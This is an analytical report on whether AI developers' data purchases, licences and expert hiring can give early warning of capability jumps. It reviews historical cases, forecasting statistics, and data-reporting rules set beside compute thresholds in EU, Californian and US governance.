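Job advertisements are another possible signal. In early 2026 Mercor's *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* offered $60 to $85 an hour for original graduate-level problems, and Mercor's *Mathematicians* sought people to write proofs and reasoning datasets. Both were for an unnamed AI laboratory. Several developers were probably hiring. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* discusses similar adverts for olympiad medallists and suggests that some may have come from xAI. The adverts also no longer show when a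 project is under way. Mercor's *Mathematics Expert* stays open "whether or not a matching project is running this week".

OpenAI's disclosure came too late to serve as an early warning. OpenAI last updated its summary of Astra's training content on 2 September 2026, one day before the release. The summary lists Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler, unnamed private datasets, users' conversations, synthetic data and material made by vendors. It gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and does not mention mathematics. OpenAI collected some of the data as late as 6 August, so even an observer who had seen that material arrive would have had only four weeks' notice.

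Other kinds of evidence gave better warning. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas. A site of that size is hard to hide, but it does not indicate an advance in mathematics. Astra's mathematical results gave a specific but short warning. People who followed the field knew of them about a month before the model's release, and *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* was already discussing in August what they would mean for mathematicians.

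The FrontierMath rise should probably count as a miss. OpenAI or its rivals may have bought large amounts of mathematical work privately, but an observer could not have predicted from any known public purchase which developer would advance or when.

### What practice still requires

A defender of data signals can reply that practice still needs problems, a way to grade answers and a strong pretrained model, and that developers buy some of these. In *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, Palazzolo describes OpenAI putting detailed laboratory questions to scores of biology PhDs to improve its reasoning models. Mercor advertises that AI research teams come to it for mathematical judgment they cannot generate themselves, though it makes its money by selling that judgment.

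Data acquisition gives little warning of advances in mathematics. Every leading developer already has a strong pretrained model, so having one shows who could advance but not who will. Exams and contests provide many problems with known answers, and grading can be free. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked models to settle 68 open problems in Lean, a free language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Astra solved 3 per cent of them on a budget of $300 a problem. Because the computer can check a proof without a known answer, a developer could use such problems for practice as well as for testing.

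The reply is stronger where only people can judge the result. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it found them hard to check automatically. For tasks such as writing, it used human annotation to create examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, since models learn to exploit an unreliable grader. Developers still have to pay for expertise in such fields, as OpenAI did with its bankers. In its summary, OpenAI singles out only one kind of expert work for Astra, which is data from "experienced professionals" on office tasks. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1 per cent for its predecessor. An observer who learned of that commission early would have had a reasonable basis for a forecast.

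Data signals are therefore most likely to miss advances in fields where a computer can check the work, such as hacking, where an exploit either runs or fails. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor on software flaws from June to August 2026, most of them too recent for either model to have learned much about in training. Astra turned 39.0 per cent of the flaws into working exploits, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI has not explained the gain and may have used private security data. But a developer with a strong model, a list of published flaws and enough computing power could train the model in this skill without buying data.

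## How well the historical record supports prediction

Individual cases can support almost any view of how well data acquisition predicts AI capability. The labelled photographs of ImageNet preceded a large jump in image recognition, but IBM spent billions of dollars buying companies that held patient records, and nobody has traced a jump to those purchases. A few researchers have looked for patterns across many cases, and the best-known comparison strongly favours data.

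### Six advances and their ingredients

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross reviewed six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years. For each advance, he named a key algorithm and a key dataset, and counted how many years earlier each had appeared.

| Advance | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
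|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
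| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, a form of trial and error | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, with over 50 games | 2 |
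| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithms were on average nearly seven times as old as the datasets. Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good data had held back AI, and that deliberately building datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude. A forecaster who accepted this would watch for new datasets and expect advances about three years later.

However, Wissner-Gross started from famous advances and worked backwards, so a dataset that led to nothing could not appear in the table. Most datasets attract little use. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among datasets for language and vision tasks whose first recorded results dated from 2018, about a fifth appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. This understates the number of failures, because datasets with no recorded results were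 not counted. The average of 2.7 years therefore applies to datasets that succeeded, and a forecaster does not know whether a new dataset will succeed.

Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from its first proposal, even when the winning system used a much later variant, but he dated Watson's documents from their last update. Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, two of Watson's sources, were ten and forty years old in 2011. If we date the algorithms by their latest version instead, some would be no older than the datasets. GoogLeNet's network design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first presented its variant of Q-learning in December 2013, so they would be zero and two years old.

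Two of the datasets had little to do with learning from examples. The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of games, and DeepMind's program learned from its own play. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching up to 200 million chess positions a second. Its collection of grandmaster games was already five years old in February 1996, when an earlier version of the machine lost to Kasparov. Before the 1997 match, IBM's team built new chess chips and improved how the machine judged positions. Leaving out both cases hardly changes the averages, which become 18 years for algorithms and 2 for datasets, but only four cases remain.

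### Hardware as a rival explanation

Faster computers arrived in the same years as the datasets. By Wissner-Gross's reasoning, hardware is at least as plausible a limiting factor as data, since developers usually ran these systems on machines that were only a year or two old. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. Improvement in the six domains was mostly gradual, which also counts against the idea that old algorithms lie unused until the right dataset arrives. For image recognition on ImageNet, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

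It is even possible to describe long-run progress without mentioning data. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the available computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is a constant for overall productivity. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' spending that goes on pay. The formula accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in AI patents and 66 per cent of the variation in image-recognition results. This does not show that data was unimportant, because almost any two series that rise steadily will fit each other, and benchmark scores grew considerably faster than the formula implies.

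The same problem affects recent models. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, training datasets 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Because all three have grown together, one could argue persuasively that any one of them drove the gains in capability.

### How the comparison fared after 2016

Two later advances allow a rough check on Wissner-Gross's pattern. GPT-3 appeared 12 years after Common Crawl began copying the web and three years after researchers published the Transformer. AlphaFold 2, which also uses the Transformer's central mechanism, appeared 49 years after the Protein Data Bank opened. In both cases the data was much older than the algorithm. But if we date the data by its last update, as Wissner-Gross did for Watson, the lags shrink to about one year for GPT-3 and two for AlphaFold 2. Almost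 any archive that keeps growing will show a short lag under that rule, so short lags are weak evidence that new data triggered an advance.

Wissner-Gross also thought developers might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines that could, within a few years, pass standardised exams or write long creative works at a human level, and that they lacked only the right datasets. He was right about the exams, as OpenAI's GPT-4 passed many of them in March 2023, but largely wrong about what developers lacked. GPT-4's developers needed the Transformer, which did not exist in 2016, and far more compute than anyone used then, while much of the necessary text was already on the web.

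In speech, translation and image recognition, researchers already had a method that improved with more examples, and advances followed within a few years of a large new dataset. The voice recordings from GOOG-411 also fit this pattern. These cases support a weaker claim, that forecasters can reasonably expect a short lag when a suitable method already exists. Forecasters should not apply the three-year average to datasets in general.

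### CIFAR-10 and the papers that used it

In *How small is big enough?*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) studied far more material than six famous cases. They examined open labelled datasets, which are free collections of examples with the correct answers attached, and concentrated on CIFAR-10. It contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. Students labelled the pictures at a summer school in August 2008, supervised by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Alex Krizhevsky.

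The team interviewed seven people, surveyed researchers who had cited the dataset, and analysed 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. They counted how often patents and other research cited each paper. They compared papers that used different datasets, adjusting for year, field, number of authors, links to companies and several other features.

Papers from 2010 to 2014 that mentioned only CIFAR-10 received about twice as many patent citations as comparable papers that did not mention it, and 64 per cent more scientific citations. After 2014, when programs had overtaken people on the dataset, the advantage in scientific citations disappeared and the advantage in patent citations shrank to 44 per cent. Papers that used ImageNet received 47 per cent more scientific citations over the whole period.

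The interviews suggest that CIFAR-10 mattered despite its small size because researchers could test new network designs on it quickly, then move the best ones to ImageNet, which was too large for rapid experiments. Rob Fergus, who helped organise the labelling, doubted that Krizhevsky and his colleagues would have produced AlexNet without CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 was also a better clue than ImageNet to who would win the 2012 ImageNet competition, because two of AlexNet's three creators had helped to make it. An observer who ranked datasets by size would have dismissed it, since ImageNet had more than 200 times as many pictures.

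Souza and colleagues removed 23 papers from the analysis because they had far more citations than the rest and represented major breakthroughs. That is sensible for comparing ordinary papers, but it limits the study's use for forecasting, since those breakthroughs are what an early-warning system should predict. Citations also measure attention, and a paper may attract more of them simply because it uses a popular test. The survey reached only people who had used CIFAR-10, and the institute behind the dataset helped fund the research. The team calls the study primarily descriptive and does not claim to show that the dataset caused the later work.

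The analysis also covered more than 250 datasets. Someone reading about CIFAR-10 in 2009 would have had to pick it out from many others, without knowing what Krizhevsky would do next.

### Police cameras and Chinese software

The strongest statistical evidence comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), a study of Chinese facial-recognition companies that has a proper comparison group. When such a company works for a local police force, it often gets access to surveillance video that it can use to train its software. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

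They then compared how many commercial products each company released before and after its first police contract. Companies with data-rich and data-scarce contracts both gained money, contacts and reputation from police work, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the data. After one year, product releases had increased by about 1.0 more at companies with data-rich contracts than at those with data-scarce contracts. After three years the difference was 1.9, or 20 per cent of what they had produced before the contract. Growth had not differed significantly between the two groups beforehand. Allowing for company size, age and earlier output barely changed the result.

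This is good evidence that access to data can lead to more products, and outsiders could have found the contracts in a government database. But companies with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 additional products over the three years, so the extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the growth among companies with data-rich contracts.

The effect would also be hard to spot in any single company. Before their contracts, the data-rich group had released an average of 10 commercial products each, with a standard deviation of 20, so two more products would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Beraja and colleagues also counted software registrations, which do not measure whether the programs became better at recognising faces. A government might use the result to predict growth across an industry, but not to predict which company would make a capability jump.

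### Hits, false alarms and misses in the cases

The table lists 21 cases. Most are acquisitions, and some are advances that no visible acquisition preceded. An acquisition counts as a hit if a jump in capability followed it, whether or not the data caused the jump.

| Signal | Start | Publicly known | Later ability | Lag | Warning time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 1971 | 1971 | AlphaFold 2, Nov 2020 | 49 years | 49 years | Hit |
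| Million Book Project | About 2002 | By 2007 | None known | – | – | False alarm |
| Google Books | Dec 2004 | 2005, by hearsay | Gemini 1.0, Dec 2023 (use alleged) | 19 years | 18 years, or −31 months from the lawsuit | Undecided |
| GOOG-411 | Apr 2007 | Oct 2007 | Voice search, Nov 2008 | 19 months | 13 months | Undecided |
| Common Crawl | 2008 | By late 2011 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 12 years | Over 8 years | Hit |
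| ImageNet | July 2008 | June 2009 | AlexNet, 2012 | 4 years | 3 years | Hit |
| IBM's health records | Apr 2015 | Apr 2015 | None known | – | – | False alarm |
| No signal | – | – | AlphaZero, Dec 2017 | – | – | Miss |
| Microsoft buys GitHub | June 2018 | June 2018 | Copilot, June 2021 | 3 years | 3 years | Hit |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Unknown | Feb 2019 | GPT-2, Feb 2019 | Unknown | None | Miss |
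| Project Panama | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Effect unknown | Unknown | Probably −4 months to a few weeks | Undecided |
| Google's Reddit licence | Feb 2024 | Feb 2024 | Effect unknown | – | – | Undecided |
| ByteDance's crawling | Unclear | July 2024 | Doubao 1.5 Pro, Jan 2025 | Unclear | 6 months | Undecided |
| OpenAI's News Corp licence | May 2024 | May 2024 | ChatGPT search, Oct 2024 (no jump) | 5 months | 5 months | False alarm |
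| No signal | – | – | R1-Zero, Jan 2025 | – | – | Miss |
| Oxford's scans for OpenAI | Feb 2025 | Mar 2025 (training use: Sept 2026) | Effect unknown | – | – | Undecided |
| Meta's stake in Scale AI | June 2025 | June 2025 | Muse Spark, Apr 2026 | 10 months | 10 months | Hit |
| OpenAI's bankers | Unknown | Oct 2025 | GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | At least 135 days | 135 days | Undecided |
| Amazon's book scanning | By July 2026 | 2026 | None yet | – | – | Undecided |
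| Google buys Spirit's records | Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | None yet | – | – | Undecided |
| No useful signal | – | – | GPT-6 Astra's mathematics, Sept 2026 | – | – | Miss |

The table contains 5 hits, 3 false alarms, 4 misses and 9 undecided cases. Signals were right five times out of eight and preceded five jumps out of nine, but these proportions can't be generalised beyond the table. Journalists, courts and historians left good records of these cases because they were unusual. The table includes two content licences, while Rob Kelly's public list had reached 99 by September 2026. It includes none of the more than 150 data sales that SimpleClosure handled for start-ups. Most of those purchases probably led to no jump, so a complete list would contain far more false alarms.

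Depending on how the nine undecided cases turn out, the share of signals that were hits could be anywhere from 29 per cent (5 of 17, if all nine are false alarms) to 82 per cent (14 of 17, if all nine are hits).

The verdicts also depend on how long the observer waits for a jump. If it has to follow within five years of the news, the Protein Data Bank and Common Crawl become false alarms, and AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 become misses because no signal came in the five years before them. The score changes to three hits, at least five false alarms and six misses.

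Even where a capability jump followed a data acquisition, there is limited evidence that the data caused it. OpenAI could have collected GitHub's public code even if Microsoft had not owned the site, and Meta hired a new research team as well as buying a stake in Scale AI. None of the five signals indicated when the jump would come.

### From a signal to a probability

To use a signal, a forecaster needs to know how often it appears before jumps and how often it appears when no jump follows. Bayes' rule combines these with the base rate:

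P(jump | signal) = P(signal | jump) × P(jump) / [P(signal | jump) × P(jump) + P(signal | no jump) × P(no jump)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(jump | signal) is the probability of a jump given that a signal has appeared. The numbers that follow are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers followed for a year, 20 make a capability jump, a base rate of 20 per cent. A data signal appears beforehand for 16 of those 20, or 80 per cent. The table shows how much the forecast depends on how many of the other 80 developers also show the signal.

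| | Signal appears for 50% of the others | Signal appears for 10% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, then a jump | 16 | 16 |
| Signal, then no jump | 40 | 8 |
| Probability of a jump after a signal | 16 in 56, or 29% | 16 in 24, or 67% |
| Probability of a jump without a signal | 4 in 44, or 9% | 4 in 76, or 5% |

This example assumes that a large data purchase precedes 80 per cent of capability jumps. If half of the developers with no jump coming also buy data, seeing a purchase raises the estimated chance of a jump only from 20 to 29 per cent. If only a tenth of them do, the estimate rises to 67 per cent. Large companies now buy books, licences and expert work almost continuously, so the first case is probably closer to the truth for them. An unusual commission in a narrow field might be closer to the second.

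The base rate matters just as much. If 5 per cent of developers made a jump, even the more selective signal would raise the estimate to only 30 per cent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that large discontinuous jumps are rare in technology generally. It finds that sudden gains on narrow tasks do happen, but fairly infrequently. A forecaster should therefore start from a low probability for a large jump in general ability, and a higher one for a modest departure from trend in a single field.

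Combining a purchase with a different kind of evidence can improve a prediction more than finding another purchase. In the first column, a signal is 1.6 times as common before a jump as otherwise (80 per cent against 50). Suppose that a successful demonstration of a suitable method is four times as common before a jump. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the estimate from 20 to 62 per cent, with most of the increase coming from the demonstration. In practice they would overlap, since a company that has seen a method succeed is likely to buy data for it, so the real increase would be smaller.

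Economists have faced a similar problem with currency crises. In 1998 Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart proposed a system that issues a warning when any of several economic indicators crosses a threshold. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison found that a version of it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, but had several weaknesses. When Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo tested the original system in 1999, it correctly identified only 25 per cent of the months that came shortly before a crisis, and its false alarm rate was 63 per cent. Those economists had decades of monthly figures for many countries, far more than anyone has for data purchases.

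### A register of dated forecasts

A fair test would start with a public register of acquisition signals. Its keepers would define in advance what counts as a signal, such as any licence, archive sale or expert recruitment drive above a certain size. They would record each signal on the day it became public, with the buyer and likely domain where known. They would also list developers with no signals, which are needed to calculate the rate of false alarms. They would add later discoveries as new entries, so that nobody could use hindsight to improve an old forecast.

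Part of this work is already automated. *AutoDataset* (2026) describes a system that continuously scans new research papers, identifies those that introduce datasets, and adds them to a searchable index. A similar program could search court filings and job advertisements. It could not find private purchases, which developers have no reason to describe in a research paper.

Every six months, forecasters would estimate the probability that each developer will make a jump in capability in each of several domains. They would do this twice, once using only trend and compute and once with the data signals added. If the second set of forecasts proved more accurate, the data signals would have added useful information beyond trend and compute.

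In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and the researchers think the rapid adoption of reasoning models is the likely reason. Data signals would be useful if they helped to predict such a change.

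The compute half of the comparison is harder. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public records for 62 AI systems. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a result on the research organisation METR's widely used test, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. The forecasters would have to use rough ranges for compute or visible signs such as new data centres. Otherwise, data signals might look useful only because they stand in for missing information about compute.

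The register's keepers would also need to keep to one version of each benchmark. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's test and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a change of version could look like a jump in capability.

Deciding whether a jump has happened also introduces error. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. If a register used a detector with that error rate on 100 cases, of which 20 were real jumps, it would wrongly record about 30 of the other 80 as jumps. The judges should therefore require several kinds of evidence and should not know which developers had bought data.

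The keepers could score the forecasts by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a jump as 1 and no jump as 0. Lower scores are better. With the invented numbers above, a forecaster who always answered 20 per cent would score 0.160. The score would improve to 0.151 with the common signal and to 0.091 with the selective one.

The forecasters would need about 230 independent forecasts before the expected gain from the common signal was twice its statistical error, but only about 50 for the selective signal. Eight developers and five domains would supply 80 forecasts a year, so the test might detect the selective signal within a year and the weaker common signal in about three. A real test would take longer because one new method can improve several developers' models at once, so the forecasts would not be independent.

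Howe's study of 466 training runs gives a good reason to fix the rules first. Howe looked for early signs that small models were about to move from memorising examples to learning a general rule. One family of indicators looked very strong at first, then failed a confirmation test whose terms Howe had set in advance. Howe calls indicators without this sort of discipline "weather lore, not weather forecasting". Probabilities that were accurate under some training conditions were also wrong under others. A register might have the same problem if developers switched from buying archives to generating their own data, since the old hit rates would no longer apply.

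The register could test only what outsiders can see. If a developer secretly bought the data that caused a jump in capability, the register would record a miss. A poor score would therefore be evidence against predicting jumps by watching purchases from outside, but it wouldn't settle how much data matters to the models. Google's purchase of Spirit's records would be a good early entry.

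## Whether data monitoring could complement compute-based oversight

A public register of signals can include only what outsiders can find out. Governments could learn more by ordering developers and their suppliers to report what they buy and sell. Several governments have already written rules that depend on training compute. Similar rules for data would be worth having only if they gave officials information missing from compute figures before a model was finished.

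### Why governments chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to oversee than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

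Sastry and colleagues rate data lower on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Main difficulty with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | People can move it on hard drives or over the internet |
| Excludable | High | Medium | An owner can lock up a private archive but cannot recall published copies |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | A token count does not show quality or subject |
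| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Anyone can write text or publish a dataset |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero was built on a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 59 terabytes of plain text, which would fit on three large hard drives.

However, these ratings treat all data alike. Nobody could track everyone who holds a copy of Common Crawl, but few organisations can produce new laboratory measurements on dangerous viruses, because the work takes expensive experiments, trained staff and secure buildings. Organisations that have not published their results can also decide who gets them. Such data would probably score much better than web text on three of the four properties, at least until somebody leaked it. A monitoring system should therefore concentrate on a few specialised kinds of data and ignore most bulk purchases of books and web pages, even though these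 attract more publicity.

### What compute thresholds miss

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *The Closing Window* argues that such thresholds work only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and any model developers can train below the threshold is safe enough to ignore.

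Better methods make models below a fixed compute threshold more capable every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient annually. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need 10^25 in a little over two years. At the tenfold annual improvement that Anson Ho considers most likely for software of all kinds, the same reduction would take one year.

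Gundlach and colleagues also compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Using a scaling law like Chinchilla's, they calculate that the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms, while the richer one gets less and less from its extra spending. The result depends on both developers training on the same kind of text, and the team is unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Even if it does, the richest developers would reach each level of ability first, so a compute threshold could give notice of a new general ability but would be much worse at tracking its spread.

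Small models can also do well in a narrow field. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on RefCOCO, which tests how well a model outlines the object that a phrase describes. Scores measure how closely the outlined area matches the correct one, up to a maximum of 100. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, a more general Google model with 3 billion, scored 73.4. In another of the paper's examples, researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to answer questions from documents, and it overtook OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which normally performed much better.

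Gupta and colleagues describe their work as experiments on the role of dataset size, but they took the RefCOCO scores from published papers. The two models differ in design and training as well as in data, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the data contributed. As evidence of efficiency gains, they report that accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent in less than a year while computation fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. This evidence is also weak, because those operation counts are for classifying a single picture, whereas legal thresholds are based on the operations used in training.

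Better evidence comes from biology, where developers have deliberately left out part of the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes two cases. The developers of ESM3, a protein-design model, removed viral proteins from its training data, and it became noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and it did poorly on a task involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing kind of data, its predictions improved. A compute total would not reveal any of these choices, although they affected what the models could do in one of the most dangerous fields.

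### Training spread over many sites

Governments can find a large data centre from its power use or from satellite pictures, but a developer might divide the work among many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models this approach and estimates that about $31 million of hardware would be enough to exceed the EU's threshold without any site being large enough to require registration under existing or proposed rules. Exceeding California's would take about $3.8 billion.

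Such training is inefficient. Rahman estimates that the more expensive run would produce a model only as good as one that a normal data centre could train with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The figures extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this type, which used less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The immediate danger is probably modest, since a company that isn't trying to evade the law has little reason to accept the extra cost.

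Rahman assumes that the developer has all the good training text it needs, and concedes that this assumption is generous. The largest runs would require tens of trillions of different tokens. A developer whose chips were hidden could download public web text unnoticed and train on the best of it several times, so monitoring data would help catch it only if it needed something that was not on the web. Rahman recommends tracking chips, registering clusters by memory as well as speed, and encouraging whistleblowers.

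Official compute figures have other weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers thresholds a useful first screen but notes that they do not cover what happens after training, when a developer may let the model compute for longer before answering. This second gap would remain even if officials knew every dataset used in training.

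### Dataset reports and identity checks

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose two measures to give officials the information about data that they lack. One is mandatory reporting. Developers above a certain threshold would send a government auditor details of their pretraining and post-training datasets, including sizes, sources, composition and filtering methods, and would report significant changes in how they handle data. Companies that sell data would also report, and all reports would go through a secure, confidential government platform. Smaller developers would be exempt at first.

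The other measure is modeled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A vendor that received a large order, or one for a sensitive type of data, would verify the buyer's identity with an independent source. It would keep a record of the buyer and the transaction, and for certain datasets tell the government who had asked for them. Regulators would decide which orders were large or sensitive enough to require these checks.

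Suppose a chemistry-data company receives a $2 million order from an unfamiliar start-up. Besides confirming that the start-up exists, the vendor would have to ask who owns it and who will receive the data, because the start-up might be buying for an AI laboratory that wants to remain anonymous. If the laboratory then used the data in a large model, its own report should also list the purchase. An auditor who found the sale in the vendor's report but not in the laboratory's would know to ask about the discrepancy.

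A two-line notice within days of a sale would be more useful for early warning than a perfect description that arrives with the finished model. The vendor's report may therefore be the most useful part of the proposal, because the vendor knows about the sale before the developer has trained a model on the data.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce their measures in stages. Data owners would first hide canary tokens, unique strings of characters, in sensitive files. Developers would have to search their training data for these strings and remove any files containing them. Reporting and identity checks would follow, then compulsory filtering of harmful content if necessary. Canary tokens could help enforce a ban on using certain files, but they would seldom give early warning because they reveal a file only after somebody has copied it.

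The team acknowledges that synthetic data could undermine data monitoring, because a developer can produce it privately without a vendor. They reason that a model without a dangerous ability could not generate the data needed to teach that ability to another model. But a model not covered by the rules could generate such data if it had the ability, and the data might then spread. They also expect more efficient methods to reduce the amount of data developers need, which would make purchases harder to notice.

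Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, suggest a more ambitious arrangement in which a public trust would collect web text and human feedback, license them to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and check that the developers trained on nothing else. Their aim is to share the profits of AI more fairly, but each licence request would also show when a developer sought data. It is hard to see how the trust could gain the necessary control over training data when every large developer already has its own copy of the web.

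### What developers must disclose now

None of the current rules on training data was designed to give early warning. The table compares them with the EU's compute rule and a US order that is no longer in force.

| Rule | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Early enough to warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Main public datasets, leading web domains, general descriptions of other sources, size within broad ranges | Public | By the model's release | No |
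| EU technical documentation | How the developer obtained and selected data, and how much | AI Office | On request | Only if officials ask early |
| EU compute notice | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing | Often, but it gives no subject |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of datasets, including purchases and dates of first use | Public | Before release | Hardly |
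| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Large training runs, clusters and safety-test results | Federal government | Before a large training run | Yes |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training. Developers must name the crawlers they used, say when they collected web pages, and list the web domains in the top 10 per cent by amount of content. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* adds that they must give the date they last acquired data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

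The form is least informative about private purchases. Developers need to disclose little about licensed material. They must name private datasets obtained from other third parties only if the datasets are publicly known, and can otherwise describe them in general terms. An archive that a developer bought quietly could therefore remain unidentified after the model's release. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". The European Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets.

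The size ranges are also too broad to show growth. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so a developer could go from 11 trillion tokens to 100 trillion and still report the same range. A summary may not be final until just before release, as happened with OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stricter enforcement would improve the summaries but would not make them available sooner.

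The AI Act lets the Commission classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. The Commission can consider the quality or size of the training dataset, among other criteria such as the number of users. The Act sets no token threshold for a worrying dataset. Officials can request technical documentation that is more detailed than the public summary, but they first need a reason to ask, and a vendor's report could provide one.

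California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their datasets before releasing generative AI to people in the state. They must disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether they bought or licensed any of the material, when they collected it, and when they first used it in development. If developers give precise dates, researchers could, after a few years, have a record of roughly how long models take to go from first use of the data to release, which historical cases rarely provide. The disclosures would still come too late to give warning of the models they describe.

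The US executive order of October 2023 came closest to what an early-warning system needs. Sastry and colleagues explain that it required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large clusters and share the results of safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 FLOP, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Officials had to know what data a model was trained on to apply the lower threshold, so the order already combined a data signal with a compute signal. The largest version of ESM3 used about 10^24 FLOP, and a model like it would exceed only the biological threshold.

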